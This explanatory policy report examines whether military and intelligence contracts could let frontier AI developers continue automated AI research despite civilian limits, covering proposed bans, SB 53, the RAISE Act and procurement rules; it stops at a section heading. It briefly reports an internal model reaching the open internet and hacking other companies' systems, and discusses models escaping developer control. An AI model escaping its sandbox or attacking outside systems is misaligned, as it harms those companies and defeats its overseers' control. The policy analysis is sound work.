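# Defense Contracts and Civilian Limits on Automated AI Research

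## What the limits would restrict and what a defense contract is

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do most of the work, such as designing experiments, writing code and training new models. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made it an explicit goal. During 2026, members of Congress, company heads and company employees proposed ways to disclose, slow or forbid it. Some of these developers also work for US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025).

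Civilian rules often do not cover military activity, and the government can order that military work be kept secret. A developer might therefore be able to use a military or intelligence contract to continue research that a civilian limit would otherwise restrict or expose. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this. Whether a developer could do so depends on what the limit restricts and what a defense contract allows the two parties to do.

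### Automated AI research

Suppose a developer wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of computing. Its current model reads the records of earlier training runs and proposes thirty changes to the training method. It writes the code for each change, trains thirty small test models overnight, scores them, and combines the changes that worked. It then starts the large training run that produces the next model. People set the budget and read a summary at the end. If the new model does the same for its own successor, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

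Parts of this already happen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which the company's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Directing a whole research program and training a frontier successor are larger steps. Measurements conflict on how much automation has sped up AI progress so far.

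All of this can take place inside the company with a model that never reaches a customer, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover it. It is also hard to say where restricted research would begin, because engineers at every frontier developer already use AI to write code. IFP lists which activities to slow among the unsettled questions.

The case for limits is that automating AI research could give models dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before defenses are ready, and could leave people with less control over what the models do. IFP considers these risks plausible enough to prepare for, but concedes that they are hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

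### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. It had 1,171 signatories by one early count, more than 1,200 according to Fortune (2026), and more than 1,300 according to a later figure from IFP. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

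The signatories argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked Washington only to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown, and their statement does not mention military work. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It expects that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and it offered to help build the means to do so.

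"Pacing" has no agreed meaning, and how contract work would count depends on the definition. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI systems above a given level of ability are created in a jurisdiction. Under that definition, a model from a secret military program counts the same as a commercial one. IFP would instead identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and, once a threshold is passed, give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or practical applications. A government customer that paid for the risky activities would then counteract those incentives.

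### Limits in force and limits proposed

No federal or state law in the US currently bans automated AI research, and a developer needs neither a permit nor a defense contract to do it. The limits under discussion are required disclosure, required testing, a power to stop a training run, and bans. Some would be laws that civilian authorities administer, and others are public commitments that companies enforce on themselves.

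Of these, only disclosure duties have become law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety frameworks that also cover models used inside the company, but require nothing specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23. The act would add confidential reports to the Commerce Department on risks from internal use.

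Testing remains voluntary. In his June essay Amodei proposed that an outside body test every model above a set amount of training computation for four dangers, one of them automated research that could speed up the other three. A draft bill in the House, the Great American AI Act, would subject large developers to audits by licensed private organizations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. So far there is only an accord, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It deals with internal controls, an internal team to check them, independent outside audits and oversight by a committee of the board, and it covers training as well as deployment. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates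 no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. A signatory that broke it would therefore risk little beyond its reputation.

Congress has passed no law that lets an official halt a training run because it automates AI research. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*), but that order restricted who could use finished models. Amodei's June proposal would similarly have let the government block deployment, which would not have restricted research inside the company unless "deployment" included internal use.

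By November, Amodei (2026) had gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and let the government block risky training. The speed limit is a compulsory wait before a new model may help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days.

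Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems now in use. The sponsors' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for a pause in advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and for prison terms of up to 20 years.

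The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could win some Republican support in the next Congress.

### How a defense agreement works

A defense agreement is a binding deal between a company and a government agency, which may be a military service, a Pentagon office or an intelligence agency. Only an official with written authority can sign for the government. That official is a contracting officer for an ordinary procurement contract, or an agreements officer for some of the more flexible forms. An authorized executive signs for the company. A developer can also work as a subcontractor to a cloud provider or defense firm that holds the main contract.

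Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing, accounting and other matters. Congress has also allowed the Pentagon to use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many of those rules and leave more terms to negotiation. Many of these agreements pay for prototypes. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, a prototype can be something other than a physical object, such as a proof of concept or a pilot that applies commercial technology to a defense purpose, provided that the project bears directly on military effectiveness. If the prototype succeeds and the agency chose the company by competition, the agency can buy the product without a new competition. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. Together, the two sections look broad enough to let an agency pay for research on how to train models.

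The figure in a news report about such an agreement is usually its ceiling value, the most the government may pay over the agreement's life. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI developers, for instance, had ceilings of $200 million each. The agency commits the money in stages and may never spend the full amount. Nobody can tell from the ceiling alone how much work the company is doing, or what kind.

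A statement of work sets out the tasks and what the company must deliver. Some agreements fix all of this at the start, with payments tied to milestones. Others are frameworks under which the agency places orders as needs arise, each with its own description, price and deadline. The parties can change the work by signing a modification. In many ordinary contracts, the contracting officer can also order certain changes within the contract's general scope without the company's agreement, and the company can claim the added cost. In "other transaction" agreements, who can change what depends on the negotiated terms.

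Because agreements can be modified, the first announcement may not show whether later work will include restricted research. An agreement that starts with an office assistant for military staff could in principle grow to include model training, if its scope is wide enough and the agency has money for it.

A company can often do unclassified work with its ordinary staff and systems, although the agreement may still restrict what it publishes. For classified work, the company needs a facility clearance, employees with personal clearances and a need to know, and computers that the government has approved for classified material. The agency tells the company in writing what is classified. Only government officials, not the company, have the authority to classify research. One agreement can cover both kinds of work, and the public may know that an agreement exists without knowing what the company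 does under it.

Most work a developer might do for an agency is not automated AI research. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Such work applies an existing model to a mission. Training that model's successor is a separate activity, and a contract for cyber operations does not by itself pay for that training or exempt it from any law.

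### Conditions for a way around the limits

A defense contract would offer a way around civilian limits only if four conditions held at once.

The law must allow the contractor's work. It could do so through a national security exemption, which puts military or intelligence activity outside the law's reach, or through a definition too narrow to cover the work. State laws face a further obstacle in intergovernmental immunity, the constitutional rule that states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. A federal ban with no exemption would bind a contractor like anyone else. No ban is in force today, so a contract could help a developer escape at most state disclosure requirements and the company's own promises.

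It must also be possible to keep the work secret, though how much this matters depends on the limit. If a law explicitly exempts military work, the developer breaks no rule, and secrecy mainly helps it avoid public anger and an attempt in Congress to remove the exemption. If the law has no exemption, secrecy only conceals a violation, which officials or congressional committees with the right clearances might still discover. Secrecy weakens voluntary commitments most, because outsiders cannot object to a breach they cannot see.

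The government and the developer must both want the arrangement, or one must be able to compel the other. Their interests could easily differ, since an agency may prefer to buy finished models and leave the research to the company, and a developer may not want the government to gain rights over its most valuable methods. The government's strongest means of compulsion is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept certain defense orders and fill them before other customers' orders. How far that power would extend to training a new AI model is unsettled.

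Finally, enough computing power and staff must be available. Frontier training runs occupy very large data centers and need specialists whom few companies employ. A classified project would need both inside approved facilities, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who ordinarily cannot hold a US security clearance. An unclassified project could use the developer's existing computers and staff, but far more employees and suppliers would know about it.

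## Three views on whether contracts would let restricted research continue

Few writers have asked directly whether a defense contract would let a developer continue research that a civilian limit restricts. Three positions emerge from the larger literature on related matters, such as how the Pentagon buys AI, where research would go during a pause, and how to protect the most capable models from theft. Critics of military procurement give reasons to think contracts would leave a serious gap in any limit. Skeptics can answer that a contract is a slow and awkward way to continue this research, and that developers may not want one. Advocates of government control argue that the state should have the research done at its own secure sites even while it restricts civilian companies, because rivals will not stop.

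### The case for a serious gap

This case starts from how loosely the US government supervises the AI it already buys. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) offers the most detailed criticism. It is a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. It covers how the military buys and uses AI but does not discuss automated AI research, so applying its findings to that research is an inference.

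Ordinary procurement rules give officials several occasions to ask what a company is doing and what the work costs. Toh and Ayoub describe how Congress and the Pentagon have removed many of these occasions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered his department to buy software by default through one of two fast methods, including the other transaction agreement. Under these agreements, contractors don't have to certify their cost data, and the statutes that promote competition don't apply. Contractors also have more room to keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop. The Pentagon spent $1.8 billion through these agreements in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. The terms would attract a developer that wanted government backing for its research without giving up its methods.

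Toh and Ayoub argue that agencies can also set aside the rules on the technology's risks. The main rules came from President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which let an agency's chief AI officer waive required tests and impact assessments if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could renew the waiver each year without limit. Agencies did not have to give Congress their lists of high-impact uses. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that President Trump issued his own national security memorandum in June 2026, so some of these details may have changed since Toh and Ayoub wrote.

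Toh and Ayoub's central complaint is secrecy. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has described a "double black box", in which people cannot fully explain how an AI system reaches its results and the agency that uses it keeps its operations secret. Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the private contractor, which can keep its technology and business relationships from the public and sometimes from the Pentagon. Public databases leave out classified contracts and give little detail on the purpose or progress of the others. About half of other transaction agreements go to groups of companies, and the records do not always show which member does the work. Congressional committees could ask questions, but Toh and Ayoub think they often lack the expertise, information and incentive to press for answers.

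Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has raised a separate problem with the awards the Pentagon made to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. She objected that proper testing and risk assessment would normally have taken much longer than the department had allowed. According to the published account of her criticism, research and development projects might not require such checks at all. Automated AI research would fit that category, so a developer could then gain a government sponsor without passing an independent safety review.

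Under the 2025 contracts, the companies also give the Pentagon forecasts of the dangers of their own future models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Khlaaf called the forecasting arrangement a conflict of interest. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions. Nothing suggests that these deliverables include training successor models, but the public cannot check.

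Critics can quote officials to argue that the government would want the work. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) reports that Michael said the department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. An official with that outlook would have little reason to reject a proposal for faster research because of safety concerns.

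The companies and the administration are also close. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise on AI, though it says they will take no part in its contracts with the private sector. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which doubts the wisdom of a pause, also describes the growing tie between developers and security agencies as potentially troublesome. It cites a June executive order that told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered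 frontier models".

Opponents of a pause give another reason to expect a gap. The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which discusses a pause at about the level of GPT-4, predicted that restrictions would push research on AI capabilities underground and into countries with looser rules. Classified programs are one place where it could continue out of public view. If a limit applied only to private companies, military laboratories could in time overtake them. Governments would then need an agreement covering secret military programs to restrain AI research, and compliance would be much harder to check than with a rule for commercial data centers.

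This argument's weak point is that it treats poor oversight as legal permission. When Congress exempts an agreement from the rules on cost data, it removes a duty that the contractor owed to the government as its customer. The contractor must still obey other laws, such as a state disclosure statute or a future federal ban, unless those laws have their own exemptions, so a secret, untested project could still be illegal.

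The evidence that the government would want the work is also less direct than it appears. Michael demanded freedom to use software for any lawful purpose, but he did not say that the Pentagon should pay for research in which models train their successors.

This position therefore depends more on the law than on the other three conditions for a way around the limits. If a statute does not cover contract work, officials who think like Michael might welcome the research, and the secrecy that Toh and Ayoub describe would help hide it. Critics of procurement say little about the fourth condition, which is whether a developer could assemble the computers and staff for such a project.

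### The case that contracts are a poor route

No single author makes the full opposing case. Its parts come from reporting on the contracts, analysts' complaints that the Pentagon is slow, and the Pentagon's own description of its problems.

Defense agreements are small compared with what the industry spends. The four 2025 agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million. That is less than 1% of the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI, which Hegseth proposes to draw on in the AI strategy issued in January (Department of War, 2026). In late 2024, much of the military's generative AI work still appeared to consist of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

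Leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, according to the Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). If a developer wanted to do all of this work under contract, the contract would have to cover much of the company.

The argument from size is weaker if the government does not have to pay for the research. A law might exempt any work done for the military, whoever funds it. A small contract could then protect a large program that the company funded itself. This would depend on how the legislature drafts the exemption, especially whether it covers the company, the model or only the tasks in the contract.

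Small agreements can also grow. Toh and Ayoub found that annual defense revenue at Palantir, a data company, rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and that the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone and satellite images, began as a pilot in 2017 and is now a permanent part of the defense budget.

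Another objection is delay, since a company without an agreement or clearances would have to obtain them before starting any classified research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticized the department for moving its chief AI office out of the top leadership and into its research and development organization, which could signal to the military that AI was not ready for general use. Hegseth's own strategy lists "blockers" he wants to remove, including contracting, security authorizations, testing and hiring.

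Setting up a classified project could easily take longer than the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed wait, so a developer would save time only if it already had an agreement in place. A contract would be more useful against a ban or a long pause. The Pentagon can move quickly when it wants something, however. In February 2026 it reached an agreement with OpenAI that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed".

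A contract also commits the developer to specific work. The Intercept reports that under the 2025 agreements, the companies build prototypes for military tasks, brief officials on new models, teach seminars and take part in simulated crises. The same documents refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. This is the listed work closest to model development, but it describes adapting a model to a military task. For a contract to cover automated research, an official would have to write it into the agreement and explain what the military would gain.

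The official would then have reason to watch the company. In the 2025 agreements, the companies promised to tell the Pentagon how their models perform and how the technology is likely to develop, so that it could avoid "strategic surprise". The leaders of the main projects in Hegseth's strategy must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. A company that hoped to keep its most advanced research to itself would be taking on a customer that wants to know about it.

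This supervision is limited because a program manager checks whether the company delivers what the Pentagon paid for, and does not enforce a state's disclosure law or a company's public promise. The manager may also be unable to judge the work. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with technology companies, reviewed how its contractors were applying its guidelines on responsible AI. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit found contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Defense Department lacked suitable staff and tools and depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

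Developers may refuse to do the restricted research under a defense contract. Anthropic turned down a follow-up deal because the Pentagon would not accept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. OpenAI says its agreement also rules out certain uses. A developer might also object to research that removes people from the design of new models, or might fear losing employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

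However, one developer's refusal would not stop others from continuing restricted research under contract. Google, OpenAI and xAI all reached agreements for classified use after Anthropic declined. If one developer gained an advantage this way, the others would face pressure to follow. The terms of other transaction agreements also weaken one common reason for refusing, the fear that the government would acquire rights to the company's methods.

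Officials may be reluctant as well. Klare sees the two directives Trump issued in June 2026 as a sign that the administration, which at first left companies largely free, has become more cautious about advanced models, although faster adoption is also a stated aim of both. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that at the end of September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If that approach continues, civilian limits may stay so light that no developer needs a way around them.

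Skeptics thus rely mainly on two of the four conditions: that both parties want the arrangement, and that the developer can assemble enough computing power and staff. Their arguments are persuasive when applied to a company considering moving its ordinary research into today's contracts. They would be weaker if a strict limit made such research valuable enough to justify a large new program, or if a small agreement were enough to gain an exemption. Today's agreements are small and slow, but that doesn't show that the law would forbid the arrangement.

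### The case for research under government control

The first two views treat contract work as a possible loophole in a limit on research. The third would make such work official policy. Proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI" have circulated for several years, and in one version the government would direct all further development, with the Defense Department organizing and funding it. Two documents from 2026 can be used to support a narrower policy, in which the government restricts civilian research and continues the most dangerous part under its own control. Hegseth's January strategy gives reasons for speed, and the Institute for Progress report gives reasons to use secure government sites. Neither document recommends the policy, so this case too has to combine separate arguments.

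#### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy is a six-page memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders and military commanders, dated January 9, 2026, with a classified annex. It is the department's third plan in four years for speeding up its use of AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven projects in areas such as battle management, simulation and office work. He also promises substantial spending on access to computing power, and calls for technical standards for new secure data centers and special pay to attract technical staff, all of which a government would need to run its own frontier research.

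Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behavior matches what its developers intend. Hegseth does not define the word, give evidence for the comparison, or say how badly aligned a system would have to be for its risks to outweigh those of moving too slowly.

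Hegseth's immediate subject in this sentence is the armed forces' deployment of AI. In the next sentence he orders officials to measure how quickly the seven projects put AI into use. The unclassified text does not mention AI systems that do AI research, so the sentence does not amount to a decision to pursue recursive self-improvement. It does show how the department's head weighed caution against delay, and the same judgment would presumably guide a decision on whether to sponsor faster research.

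Critics have challenged both halves of the comparison. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, a writer for Inkstick objects that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts AI, not by how reliable the systems are. Singh (2026) argues in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that Hegseth takes an arms race for granted. She writes that nobody outside the developers can measure who is winning, and that the numbers come from companies that profit from them.

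Other passages in the strategy suggest less interest in state-run research. Hegseth prefers competition among small teams to central planning, and expects to rely on commercial models and private capital. He wants suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. This approach depends on companies continuing to produce new models for the open market. A civilian limit would slow that supply, which might give the Pentagon a motive to pay for the research directly, but might equally lead it to lobby against the limit.

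Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive the department's internal rules on testing, for example, but not a ban passed by Congress. Congress would have to write an exemption for the government to continue research under such a ban.

#### The Institute for Progress report

The August 2026 report by Fist and colleagues develops the security argument further. They estimate that US AI models are about eight months ahead of China's and that the US has roughly ten times as much computing power. They warn that limits enforced only in the US may put American companies at a disadvantage. They also say that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model that could fully automate AI research would be a prime target, because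 a thief could use it to train further models.

One of their 23 recommendations is that the government build a prototype of a highly secure computing cluster. The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and research centers such as RAND would take part. They would aim for one of the two highest levels on RAND's security scale. No commercial AI data center comes close to the top level today. If necessary, a company could transfer a very sensitive model to the government site. Evaluators could also test new models there with less risk that one would escape onto the internet. The authors consider this particularly useful for models that AI systems developed with little human supervision.

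They cite RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. These figures are modest for the AI industry, but they are for an inference facility, which runs finished models. Automated AI research involves training and comparing many models, and a site built to guard and test one model may be far too small for that. The recommendation supports secure storage and testing more than it supports transferring a research program to the government.

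Advocates of state control could still use this reasoning to argue that, if a dangerous model is going to exist, it is better kept in a guarded government facility than in a commercial data center that foreign spies can enter. Even some campaigners for strict limits accept part of the argument about rivals. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues for prohibiting artificial superintelligence, but concedes that a unilateral ban on the useful systems that lead up to it would hurt the US, and notes that China is investing massively in AI for war.

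Fist and colleagues themselves draw different conclusions from the American lead. They want to lengthen it, through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, to give the country more time to manage the risks. They favor a conditional form of pacing and want the Commerce Department to be the government's lead agency on frontier AI. They would also use government contracts to support safety. For example, CAISI could subsidize computing power for a company's alignment researchers or pay for better monitoring of its models. Such contracts would strengthen a limit on dangerous research.

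#### Testing the argument for state control

The strength of the argument about rivals depends on the size of the lead and the length of the limit. A single 90-day wait would use up about three months of the eight-month lead if it delayed American progress by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down. Three such waits would use up all of it. On those assumptions, a short, one-time delay looks tolerable, but a long unilateral ban could eliminate the lead. The argument for continuing the research in secret is therefore much stronger against a ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed than against Amodei's speed limits.

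Supporters of limits also worry about more than security. Guards and isolated networks make it harder for someone to steal a model or for the model to escape, but they do not ensure that a model designed by another model will behave as its users intend once they connect it to real systems. If the sponsor had also accepted Hegseth's view that delay is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, research at the best-protected site in the country might be among the least cautious.

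A government that considered automated research dangerous enough to ban would have a similar reason not to conduct it in secret. Advocates can reply that the danger depends on who does the research and how well they guard it, as with nuclear weapons work. That reply is coherent if the main fears are theft and misuse, but less convincing if the main fear is that nobody yet knows how to control the resulting systems.

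The Pentagon relies on private developers for its most capable models, so research under government control would probably run through a contract with one of them. Critics of procurement could therefore see a gap in the same agreement that advocates of state control would call a national program. Which description fit would depend on how the government had authorized the work. Congress could debate an exemption, fund the research and give named committees the right to inspect it, or an agency could add the research to an existing agreement without any public decision. Hegseth's strategy of removing obstacles quickly makes the second course easier to imagine.

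The case for state control depends on whether the government would want to sponsor the research and could gather the computing power and specialists to do it. Secrecy matters less, because a program that Congress had openly exempted would need it mainly to protect its models.

Secrecy would create a different problem if the US were also seeking an agreement with China. Fist and colleagues write that technical methods of checking an agreement can work only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers. A secret American research site would be such a data center. If Chinese intelligence found or even suspected it, China's leaders would have less reason to limit their own research, and the exemption would have helped cause the race that its advocates cited to justify it.

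## Whether frontier AI laws apply to work done for the military

California's frontier AI law has exceptions that could cover some work done under a defense contract, but they exempt a contractor from little more than disclosure duties. Exceptions would matter much more under a ban. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for contractors, and the published summaries of the Sanders-Casar ban describe none. A state probably couldn't apply a ban on automated AI research to military work, even if its legislature wanted to.

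### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, provides the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and report on risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

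#### The clause on federal contracts

Under Section 5(d), the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. The legislature did not define a strict conflict, but the natural reading is that one exists when the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract.

If the National Security Agency bought access to a new model under a contract that forbade the company to reveal that the model existed, supplying the model would count as deployment. The company would normally have to publish a report giving the model's release date and intended uses. Publishing it would breach the contract, so that duty would not apply. The company would still have to publish reports on its commercial models, because the act does not apply only where it conflicts with the contract.

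Suppose the Pentagon paid a developer to have its current model design and train a successor, under an agreement with no terms on disclosure. The developer could do the research and still send California its risk summaries, so the two obligations would not conflict, even if the filings cost money or caused embarrassment. The military purpose of the work would not create a conflict either, because a conflict must come from the terms of the contract.

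Many agreements would fall between these examples. For instance, a contract might forbid disclosure without the contracting officer's written approval. The company would have a good claim to a strict conflict if the officer refused, but a weak one if it had never asked.

The main weakness of section 5(d) is that the agency and the developer write the terms. If neither wanted reports to go to California, they could agree to a term forbidding such reports. The legislature did not require the term to serve a security need or the developer to tell the state about it. A judge might still resist applying 5(d) to such a term, because section 5(b) requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But the wording of 5(d) offers little support for resisting.

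The clause also requires the contract to be between a federal entity and the developer. A subcontractor's agreement is with a cloud provider or defense firm, so read literally, section 5(d) does not cover it. The same problem could arise when the Pentagon signs an other transaction agreement with a group of companies and one member does the work. A developer that signs such an agreement itself has a better case, because the legislature did not define "contract" and an other transaction agreement is a binding deal in the ordinary sense, even though federal procurement law treats it separately.

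Secrecy terms could also conflict with the act's whistleblower protections. The act bars developers from signing contracts that stop certain safety employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A classified contract could conflict outright with an employee's right to report to the state, but not necessarily with the right to report to a federal official who has the needed clearance.

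The only duty in the act that could restrain the research itself is a large developer's duty to comply with its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to suspend automated research until certain safeguards were ready, California could penalize it for breaking that promise. A contract requiring the company to continue the research would conflict with that duty and could remove the penalty. Even without such a contract, the company could change its framework to drop the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

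#### The exclusion for federal activity

Many of the reporting duties depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

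The legislature excluded risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If the military used a model in an authorized cyberattack, the developer would not have to count the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers research by a contractor. The exclusion refers to what the government does, which is narrower than everything it pays for, and Section 5(d) shows that the legislature mentioned contractors when it had them in mind. A developer could reply that agencies act largely through the companies they hire. That argument would be fairly strong if the company's staff were running a model on a military network under an officer's direction, but much weaker if the company were training its own next model in its own data center, especially if it also planned to sell the model.

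Even a broad reading of the exclusion would not remove every duty. A developer would still have 15 days to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or bodily injury. Neither trigger uses the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion would not affect them.

#### Internal use and deployment

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. When a company uses its own model to design and train a successor, that is internal use in the ordinary sense, whoever pays for it. The act allows national security redactions in documents that a company publishes, but has no similar clause for these confidential summaries. To withhold one, a company would have to rely on section 5(d)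 or on federal secrecy law.

The duty itself asks for little. The developer passes on a summary of whatever assessments it has made. California does not prescribe their contents.

The transparency reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A federal agency is a third party, so supplying a finished model to the Pentagon counts as deployment. The definition excludes sharing a model with a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could give a military laboratory an unfinished model under a joint research agreement without having to issue a transparency report.

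California's law might not cover the research if the laboratory then ran the model on government computers to help build its successor. The company would not have deployed the model, and it could argue that the government's use was not its own "internal use", a term the legislature left undefined. If the agency itself trained the successor, California could not regulate the agency. The company would still have to cover the original model in its framework and report qualifying incidents, but state officials might learn nothing about the most important research.

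### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York has amended its law to closely match California's. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws now have the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same safety framework requirements, and the same thresholds for models and large developers. The exclusion for lawful federal activity therefore applies in New York too. Large developers must submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a new state office every three months. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

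New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's costs. This requirement is closer to a license than anything in SB 53, and it could raise a constitutional problem if New York used it to delay work for a federal agency. A contractor could probably avoid the dispute by doing the work elsewhere, since the act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

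Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws does not mention a New York counterpart to section 5(d). If there is none, a contractor that could not obey both the state and its customer would have to argue that federal law or the Constitution overrides the RAISE Act, which is harder than pointing to an exception in the act.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would replace these state rules with a federal system under the Commerce Department. None of its nine sections exempts work done under a federal contract. But the bill repeats California's exclusion of lawful federal activity, so it leaves the same doubt about contractors.

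#### Disclosure under section 4

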